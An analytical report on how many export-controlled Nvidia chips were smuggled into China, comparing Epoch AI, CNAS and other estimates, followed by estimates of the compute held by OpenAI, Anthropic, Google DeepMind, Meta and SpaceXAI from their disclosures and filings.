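The United States has required a licence to export its most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. It refuses these licences by default, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* by C4ADS, a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks. The government tightened the limits in October 2023, restricted the H20 between April and July 2025, and decided in December 2025 to allow some H200 sales. For a long time, sellers could send chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, so the largest alleged schemes began with an ordinary-looking sale to a company in Southeast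 Asia. Sending the chips on to China after such a sale is called diversion. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that since November 19, 2026, exporters have also needed licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to a group headquartered in the United States. The same rule restricts chips for data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute, equivalent to about 760 H100s.

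The most detailed estimate of the total is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It covers only chips that physically entered China, not those rented abroad. Epoch AI made two separate calculations, one starting from chips that left lawful trade and the other from chips on sale inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two results should roughly agree.

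### The alleged cases

For the first calculation, Epoch AI listed every case of diverted or missing chips it could find in indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025. It left out attempts it knew had failed. The table groups the smaller cases and adds their legal status in early December 2026. The figures are rounded, so they don't add up exactly.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e | Legal status |
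|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | US criminal investigation; the company denies wrongdoing |
| Aperia and a linked case, Singapore | 15,600 | 15,600 | Fraud charges against five people and four companies |
| Hao Global, United States | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| Others | 11,000 | 11,000 | Mostly deals that brokers described to journalists |
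| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of the compute, and no court has yet tested the quantities in either case.

Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced an indictment of Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Steven Chang, who ran its Taiwan business; and Willy Sun, a contractor (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for about $2.5 billion of servers to go to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed most of them on to China.

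Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to smuggle goods, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and that prosecutors believe Chang is living in Taiwan. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

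Sun's plea settles only Sun's own guilt, not that of the other two or how many chips reached China. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that arrived there, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI thinks other passages imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion reached China, so it assumes a total between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion in its model.

The evidence on Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, is weaker. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at its sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The table lists the difference of 50,000. Some or all of those chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit, and in Epoch AI's model the number that went to China ranges from zero to 50,000. Megaspeed doesn't appear to be the Southeast Asian buyer in the Supermicro indictment, so the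 two entries probably don't count the same chips twice.

In November, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department made an unusual public comment on an open investigation into Megaspeed. According to the summary of their statement in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), Commerce began looking into the company in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after Commerce asked it for sales records. Singapore's police also investigated Megaspeed's former chief executive and concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence of any offence, although they issued a warning for giving inaccurate information. Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs. A reliable published count could resolve the largest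 uncertainty in the table.

Singapore's main prosecution is about what buyers told server suppliers. The Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) lists fraud and money laundering among the new charges against officers of the Aperia group and the controller of another company. In November, prosecutors charged a fifth person over 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). A court could convict the defendants of deceiving their suppliers without deciding where the servers ended up.

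EconoTimes reviewed five federal cases with 14 defendants and found guilty pleas and judgments, but also a ruling that excluded key prosecution evidence.

### From allegations to a total

To get from the alleged 282,000 H100e to the amount smuggled, Epoch AI makes two adjustments in opposite directions. It removes chips that the allegations got wrong or that never reached China, and it then scales up for smuggling that nobody has detected:

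$$\text{smuggled} = \frac{\text{alleged} \times \text{share that is accurate and arrived}}{\text{detection rate}}$$

The detection rate is the share of smuggled compute that has come to light in an indictment or the press. Without the first adjustment, the arithmetic is simple:

| Detection rate | Implied total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 |
| 25% | 1,128,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 |

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, and the same cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a rate of 10% as at 80%. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion, of which authorities detect roughly 25%, and corporate fraud, at 33%. It considers these more similar to chip smuggling than drug smuggling is, because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud. It also assumes a higher rate than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender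 can reveal earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but server brokers in Southeast Asia are not very similar to tax evaders, and the rate could easily be half or double the median.

At 25%, the table gives 1.13 million H100e, but Epoch AI's published median for this calculation is only 530,000. Most of the difference comes from the first adjustment. Taking the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for Supermicro leaves about 106,000 of the 141,000 H100e, and doing the same for Megaspeed leaves about 56,000 of the 111,000. The other cases add 30,000, for a total of about 191,000. Epoch AI then applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80%:

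$$\frac{191{,}000 \times 0.8}{0.25} \approx 611{,}000$$

The remaining gap of about 13% probably comes from using midpoints instead of running the simulation. The simulation also varies the details of each case, and the median of a skewed result generally differs from the result calculated from median inputs.

Epoch AI gives two different ranges for the detection rate, 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. The range in the note is more likely to be the one used in the model. Epoch AI uses lognormal distributions for several other inputs, and if the detection rate is also lognormal, its median is the square root of the product of the two ends of its interval. That gives 24.5% for 10–60%, which matches the median in the note, and 28.3% for 10–80%. With everything else fixed, a detection rate of 10–60% would put the total between about 216,000 and 1.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's full interval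 for this calculation is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of its width comes from the guess about the detection rate.

Dividing by the detection rate also makes the estimate very sensitive to individual cases. The rough calculation above would fall from 611,000 to about 434,000 H100e if the Megaspeed inventory accounted for every chip, and rise to about 790,000 if all 50,000 missing chips had gone to China. The formula adds several undetected chips for every confirmed one, but we shouldn't infer that much about unrelated smugglers from one company's inventory.

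The same problem arises when prosecutors announce new cases. In October 2026, the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges over servers that would contain roughly 10,000 chips at the average price in the Supermicro case. If those servers were shipped before 2026, they are part of the undetected smuggling that Epoch AI's estimate already allowed for. The case would then be a reason to raise the estimated detection rate and leave the total roughly unchanged.

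A Taiwanese case offers a rare check on the share of smuggled chips that reach China. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). They allege that a senior Nvidia manager was the central figure. Only 74 of the servers (57%) reached China, according to the indictment as reported by EconoTimes. That share is near the bottom of the range Epoch AI assumed for Supermicro, but it comes from one small case and is still an allegation.

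### Counting sellers in China

Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China, so sellers there advertise and talk to reporters. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, and spoke to 11 of them. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

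Epoch AI's second calculation multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds chips that buyers obtained without a middleman:

$$\text{smuggled} = \frac{\text{sellers} \times \text{chips per seller}}{\text{share sold through middlemen}}$$

The estimate assumes that 38 to 150 middlemen each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips in 2024, and that they handled 82% of all smuggled chips. The middle values, about 75 middlemen and 1,565 chips each, give roughly 118,000 chips sold through middlemen and 144,000 smuggled in total. Multiplying the two low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips sold through middlemen, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million.

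Smuggling in 2025 is harder to estimate because reporters published less about the number of sellers, so Epoch AI widened its range for that number to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for much larger sellers for the months when the US government restricted the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips reached China in those months, and that one seller handled almost $400 million of them.

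This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e for both years combined, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The estimate could be too high if sellers exaggerated to impress customers, or if some chips passed through two sellers and each reported the sale. It could also be too low, because the largest buyers have the least need for sellers that advertise.

Epoch AI combines the two methods by averaging their simulated results, with more weight on the diversion side. The combined median is 660,000, which is above the midpoint (615,000) of the two methods' medians, 530,000 and 700,000, even though the diversion method has the lower median. This happens because the distributions are skewed. For example, if each method is equally likely to produce 200, 500 or 1,200, both medians are 500, but the nine equally likely pairs of results have averages with a median of 700.

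Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the methods' errors are independent, but the methods share some evidence. Several brokers' deals appear in both sets of cases, and some of the chips the *Financial Times* found on sale may have been those in the Supermicro indictment. The interval should therefore probably be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000, but its interval implies a slightly more than 5% chance that it doesn't.

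The width of the interval matters for policy. ChinaTalk estimates that China had about 1.37 million H100e in legally imported and domestic chips. Smuggled chips would make up 17% of China's total at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, a third at the median, and 54% at the high end.

### Two earlier estimates

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk later extended the estimate to 2025. The table shows the medians from Epoch AI's comparison, for which it ran CNAS's code and added the two earlier estimates together.

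| Period | Estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | CNAS and ChinaTalk | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Both years | Epoch AI | 466,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total is 47% higher in H100e but only 23% higher in number of chips. The rest of the difference comes from the mix of smuggled chips. Epoch AI assumed more H100s and H200s and fewer of the older A100s in 2024, and more Blackwells in 2025. The evidence for Blackwells is fairly good, since prosecutors in the Supermicro case describe shipments of B200s from April 2025 and the *Financial Times* found that the B200 was the most sought-after chip on the Chinese market.

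The three estimates have a common origin, so they confirm one another less than they appear to. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's 2024 figure. Epoch AI took its 2024 number of sellers and most of its assumptions about sales per seller from CNAS, and analysts behind both earlier estimates gave it feedback. If CNAS overestimated how much a typical seller sells, all three totals are likely to be too high. Epoch AI's calculation from its list of diversion cases is the most independent part, but it depends on the detection rate.

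CNAS also tried a cruder method, searching three Chinese online marketplaces, and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated their stock, the average was around 1,200 GPUs for listings of whole servers and 400 for listings of separate cards, which implied about 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers could easily have advertised the same stock, or stock they hoped to obtain after finding a buyer.

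In CNAS's median estimates, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024 but only 6% of the inference capacity. That year China could legally buy H20s, which are better suited to inference than to training.

### Purchases and shipments on paper

C4ADS (2026) was more cautious in September, counting only what it found in documents. In Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. In Southeast Asian trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

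Together these come to about $15 million, or 0.6% of the value in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS says the true volume is almost certainly higher, because it covered a short period and counted only chips named in the documents. Its count is a minimum, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a rival to the estimate of 660,000 H100e.

A documented purchase doesn't always prove recent smuggling. C4ADS cites, for example, a state research institute that bought four A100s, which the United States has restricted since October 2022. But Chinese companies had lawfully bought many A100s before then, and the institute could have bought some of those second-hand. The supplier wasn't an authorised Nvidia distributor, which fits either explanation. A recent purchase of B200s would be much stronger evidence, because Nvidia has never been able to sell them lawfully in China.

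### The Malaysian gap

Every shipment between two countries should appear twice in official statistics, as one country's export and the other's import. Economists call these paired records mirror statistics and use mismatches between them to look for smuggling and tax fraud. Juniewicz compared the records for servers for Epoch AI. China reported $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of exports to China, leaving $3.2 billion unexplained.

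Smuggling could produce such a gap, but so could several innocent explanations:

- Because China records where goods were made, a Malaysian-made server sold through Singapore may be an import from Malaysia in China's figures but an export to Singapore in Malaysia's.
- The servers may contain no restricted chips. They could be ordinary servers, or H20 servers from the period when those were lawful.
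- The two customs services may put the same equipment under different product codes.
- Goods that pass through a free-trade zone may not enter Malaysia's export figures.
- Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually don't.
- Goods that leave in December may arrive in January.

The last two are far too small to matter here. Freight and insurance might add a tenth to the value of a shipment, but $3.2 billion is more than five times what Malaysia recorded. The first two are serious because Malaysia does make servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began assembling server racks in the state of Johor in 2023, and that Supermicro began shipping from new capacity there, of up to 5,000 racks a month, at the end of 2024.

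Lawful H20s could explain a large part of the gap. China bought almost $18 billion of them before the April 2025 restriction. If manufacturers had put a sixth of those chips into servers in Malaysia and sold the servers through a third country, that alone would account for about $3 billion. Monthly figures could help distinguish this explanation from smuggling, since the gap should have shrunk after April 2025 if it was due to H20s and grown if it was due to smuggled Blackwells.

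If the whole gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case. But Chinese buyers often pay much more than the manufacturer's price, and if the declared value per server were twice as high, the figure would be 90,000. The gap is therefore large enough to support the low end of Epoch AI's interval for smuggling across all countries, but it can't confirm the median.

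The gap is also small next to Malaysia's GPU imports. According to Taiwanese figures cited in TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, twice the gap for two years. Malaysia was building many data centres at the time, so a surge in imports is weak evidence of smuggling on its own.

### Nvidia's answer

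Nvidia had long said that nobody was diverting its most advanced chips to China. On December 3, 2026, its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang also said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because most of the chips pass through server makers and cloud companies before anyone could send them to China.

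Nvidia also argued in 2025 that building data centres from smuggled chips made neither technical nor economic sense, because it provides service and support only for authorised products.

The prices paid are evidence against the economic half of this argument. A Chinese buyer paid $103 million for one order that Epoch AI estimates would have cost about $50 million from the manufacturer. Another order sold for $230 million, and Epoch AI estimates it would have cost about $180 million. Buyers who pay 30% to 100% extra for chips without a warranty presumably expect to get good use out of them. Some may have overestimated how well the chips would run, but such mistakes probably would not have sustained a market with dozens of sellers for two years.

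The technical half depends on what the chips are for. Training a large model ties thousands of chips together for weeks, and one failure can interrupt the whole job, so losing the manufacturer's support would make training harder. Inference is much less vulnerable to failures because each server can run its own copy of the model. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the 500 gigabytes of parameters in Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter Chinese model discussed earlier. A buyer with 300 chips could run 37 separate copies, and if one server failed, the other 36 would keep working.

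Nvidia's newest racks, which link 72 chips and need liquid cooling, are probably much harder to install and maintain without Nvidia's help. Smuggled chips may also spend more time out of service than others. If so, the figure of 660,000 H100e would overstate the useful work that China gets from them. Sellers described orders of 200 or 300 chips, which would be better suited to companies serving models than to developers training a very large one.

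## Disclosures by AI developers: how much compute they use

Knowing who owns a chip and where it is located usually isn't enough to tell which AI developer uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they run on. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google until 2026, when it added SpaceX and CoreWeave. Google and Meta own many chips, but their AI laboratories get only some of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names xAI, before SpaceX bought it, as the only major dedicated AI developer that owned most of the compute it used.

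Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) draws on developers' disclosures about their electricity and spending, press reports, and observations of data centres. It covers five American developers and, so far, no Chinese ones. It counts a chip as used if the developer has it available, so a rented chip counts even while it is idle.

### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its total capacity over several years. It reported having 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting those figures into a number of chips works much as it does for a single data centre, except that OpenAI's fleet is spread over many sites and mixes several generations of chip.

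OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts could refer to IT power or to whole facilities, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power and a 10% chance that it meant whole facilities. If it meant whole facilities, the fleet could be as small as just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI also allows for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's count. After these adjustments, its median estimate is 1,950 megawatts of IT power.

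OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips and tends to rent them for years, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling shortly before. The mix affects the estimate because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. A megawatt of IT power runs about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 1,210 H100s (1,210 H100e). OpenAI added about 1,300 megawatts in 2025, which would be 895,000 H100e if it were all H100s and 1.57 million if it were all GB200s. Epoch AI uses a mix between the two and estimates OpenAI's whole fleet at 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

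The second method estimates compute from spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Spending was rising, so the annual rate at the end of 2025 was higher than the year's total. If it grew steadily at 2.4-fold a year, it would have reached about $24 billion a year by December. Epoch AI divides its own estimate of the year-end rate by the hourly price of one H100e and gets 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million.

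The two results are within 6% of each other, and the methods share few inputs, since the spending method uses prices instead of wattages. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 H100e from the power method and 506,000 from the spending method. Epoch AI relies on the power method because OpenAI's power figures refer to a specific date, while annual spending has to be converted into a year-end rate.

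Nvidia has provided a looser check. In its annual report, it said that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of everything Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. That share would fit Nvidia's description, but Nvidia gave no percentage.

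### Anthropic: a cloud bill and a rival's memo

Epoch AI had no power figure for Anthropic in 2024, so it used reported cloud spending of $2.5 billion that year and $6.8 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily between those totals, it was running at about $4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Epoch AI lowers this to $3.58 billion because it thinks growth sped up during 2025. The lower rate gives the 209,000 H100e calculated earlier, while $4 billion would give 234,000.

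The price in that calculation, $1.95 per H100e-hour, is partly a judgment. The price of renting an H100 for one year fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less than that because it signed longer contracts and used cheaper chips, but its "compute spending" may have included things other than chip time.

For the end of 2025, the main evidence comes from a competitor. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making its rival look small, so Epoch AI allows a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 used about half of this power. Trainium2 provides about 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for Anthropic's other chips, and the blend works out as

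$$1{,}377\ \text{MW} \times 865\ \text{H100e per MW} \approx 1.19\ \text{million H100e}.$$

An error in the chip mix would change the result only slightly, since raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers it by only 15%. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon's sites in Indiana and Mississippi provided Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e. Anthropic rented many other chips too, so a total above 1 million H100e is plausible.

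The cloud bills match the memo's power figures less closely. Anthropic's bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, although according to the memo it had about three-quarters as much power. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, paid less for its chips, used less efficient ones, or counted its spending differently.

Timing alone probably explains little of the gap. If both fleets grew smoothly through 2025, Anthropic averaged about 564,000 H100e, 63% of OpenAI's average of about 897,000. Anthropic would have paid about $1.38 per H100e-hour and OpenAI about $2.07. A discount of a third is plausible for a company that uses so many Trainiums and TPUs, but the bills would also make sense if the memo overstated Anthropic's capacity.

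### Five developers compared

The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates in H100e.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,740,000 | 1,250,000–2,190,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,580,000 | 1,010,000–2,550,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,720,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,640,000 |
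| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 |

SpaceXAI's figure was 615,000 when Epoch AI launched the dataset. Its interval is the narrowest because nearly all of its chips were at the two Colossus sites, whose size SpaceX has disclosed. The main uncertainty is whether part of a second group of chips at Colossus 2 was running by New Year.

OpenAI's estimated compute is higher than DeepMind's, but there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI really had more, assuming the errors in the two estimates are independent and the distributions are roughly lognormal.

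The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are the widest in proportion to their medians, because nobody outside knows how their parent companies divide up their chips. Google had an estimated 3.4 million of its 5 million H100e running. Google's chief financial officer said that around half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025, without making clear whether this was half of the power, the money or the operations. The cloud half also includes some DeepMind compute, since businesses use DeepMind's Gemini models through Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's research and models took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

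$$0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57 = 0.46$$

That makes about 1.58 million H100e, but DeepMind's share could be from 32% to 67%. If Google published the share, the remaining uncertainty would be a factor of about 1.7, similar to OpenAI's.

Other evidence on DeepMind's share is indirect. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported spending $16.8 billion on "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, mostly shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on R&D, so the two research efforts may have been similar in size. But Alphabet's figure also includes legal costs and philanthropy, and Google pays less for its compute than OpenAI does. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. Adding the compute used to serve Gemini's consumer users could bring DeepMind's share well above half, which is hard to reconcile with the chief financial officer's statement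 unless Google's search, advertising and other products use very little compute.

Meta had an estimated 1.7 million H100e running. It said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes the systems that choose posts and advertisements. But capital spending also pays for things other than AI, so this doesn't show how Meta divides its chips. Industry analysts thought that recommendations used 50–60% of its GPUs in mid-2025, before Meta's hiring drive for its new AI lab. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share at between 33% and 80%, a range it calls rough and "vibe-sy".

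### Who pays when another company serves the model

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own clouds, and Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's. Anthropic records everything the customer pays as its own revenue, pays for the compute, and gives the cloud company a share of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and didn't pay for the compute. Since OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of that revenue.

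Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so the table includes this compute for Anthropic but probably not for OpenAI. It was roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025, and Microsoft's could have been as much as 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting both companies the same way would widen the gap between them. Anthropic's estimate is 68% of OpenAI's as published, but it would be 61% if this compute were removed from Anthropic's total, or as low as 55% if Microsoft's were instead added to OpenAI's.

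The 10% figure is an inference from a press report. Anthropic reportedly paid cloud companies $360 million in 2025, about half of its gross profit on these sales. At an 80% gross margin, the payments would be 40% of sales, so sales would be $900 million. At a 40% margin, sales would be $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses roughly $1 billion, near the low end of this range, so the true share of compute could be well above 10%.

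### The developers' share of the world's compute

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. The range comes mainly from uncertainty about how long chips take to start running after they are sold. About 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

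The September estimates support this. The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of 16 million. A longer delay would shrink Google's and Meta's working fleets as well as the world's. With a two-quarter delay, the five would have had about 5.7 million out of 12 million, or 47%. Microsoft's inference for OpenAI's models could add a few percentage points, so a share below half is likely but not certain.

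Epoch AI doesn't break down the rest, but suggests it includes smaller language model developers, companies that run openly published models, and other kinds of AI, such as image generation and recommendations. Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI research could also be large.

The share of the two biggest independent developers is probably rising. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share after $t$ years is

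$$20\% \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^t,$$

which passes 40% after about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Before then, they would have to slow down to the pace of the chip industry, or the industry would have to speed up. Epoch AI doubts that the industry could keep up for long without a dramatic acceleration in economic growth, because AI capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

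### Research and inference

Epoch AI estimates from reported spending that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, and that R&D had a larger share in 2024. About $8 billion of OpenAI's $16.3 billion in compute spending went to R&D, so Epoch AI assigns half of the fleet, or around 900,000 H100e, to R&D.

That step assumes a dollar buys the same amount of compute for both purposes. If OpenAI trained on new Blackwells and served customers on older H100s, equal spending on the two would not have meant equal H100e. The step also applies the whole year's spending split to the fleet OpenAI had in December. If inference grew faster than research during 2025, it would have taken more than half of the compute by the end of the year.

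Payments to suppliers are even less informative about what compute is used for. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, citing leaked accounts, reports that nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, but Microsoft's data centres can handle both training and inference.

The categories also overlap. Denain and Wu, in an analysis prompted by the share listings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, count generating synthetic data as R&D. But developers generate this data by running one model to produce training text for another, so the chips are doing inference for research.

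Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference more thoroughly. A model attempts a problem many times, and the developer then trains it on some or all of the attempts. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so a developer that trains on only one attempt in four uses four operations to generate text for every three it uses to train. Inference would then account for more than half of the run's operations and probably an even larger share of its chip time, because generating text uses a chip's arithmetic capacity inefficiently.

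### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's filings for its planned public share sale contain the best official cost figures from any independent developer. The company filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter figures a week later. The table combines figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Costs for individual quarters before July 2026, including the third quarter of 2025, were calculated by subtraction or from published ratios.

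| Period | Compute and infrastructure expense | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $2.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| July–September 2025 | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $3.4 billion | $4.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion |

These figures roughly match the earlier press reports, which put spending for the year at $6.8 billion. The figure for October to December 2025 is missing, but if spending followed a smooth curve between the neighbouring quarters, it was about $2.6 billion in that quarter and $7.0 billion for the year. An error in the press reports is therefore unlikely to explain why Anthropic's spending looked so low relative to its power capacity.

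The compute and infrastructure line doesn't separate inference from research. Sacra points out that it covers more than serving customers, so subtracting it from revenue doesn't give a gross margin. Assuming a margin doesn't narrow down the cost of inference much either. Epoch AI's assumptions for 2025 imply that serving customers costs between 20% and 60% of revenue, which would be $3.4 billion to $10.2 billion in the third quarter, or from a third of the compute bill to more than the whole bill.

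Anthropic can move work between the chips it rents, so knowing which chips those are wouldn't solve the problem. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has built software that assigns work to Trainiums, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips across its cloud suppliers.

Anthropic's use of its own models complicates the accounts further. No customer pays when Claude writes code for Anthropic's researchers, so the company could reasonably record the cost of that inference as R&D. If such work grew quickly, outsiders might see R&D spending rise and wrongly conclude that the company was planning a much larger training run.

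This kind of use may already be substantial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan built around AI that improves AI. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes a new warning in the amendment that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Reporting internal inference as a separate cost would help outsiders track this use, though Anthropic would still have to decide how to classify synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

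### Estimating compute in 2026

Spending has become a worse guide to the number of chips because compute prices no longer move together. Anthropic said one of the two main causes of its third-quarter operating loss was $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments. It said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its long-term contracts (also quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

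A deal between two other companies suggests how large the difference could be. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. If they are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, that is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for long contracts in August 2025.

At $1.50 an hour, Anthropic's third-quarter bill would have paid for an average of 3.0 million H100e. If the $5 billion of short-term compute cost $4.50 an hour and the rest $1.50, the average would have been about 2.0 million. The lower figure fits the known additions better. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, then gained about 280,000 by renting Colossus 1 and 200,000 at the Indiana campus, along with part of Colossus 2 and other capacity of unknown size. The bill may also have covered more than chip time, which would lower the estimate further.

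Anthropic's commitments are larger still but reveal even less about the number of chips. The amendment puts them at $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Press totals from the October filing were lower, including Forlini's $542 billion to $567 billion, but Anthropic had left the overall total blank in that version, so the difference doesn't mean that it signed $300 billion of contracts in a week. According to Sacra, about half of the money is due before 2031 and most of the rest between then and 2045, and the price of compute that far ahead can't be known.

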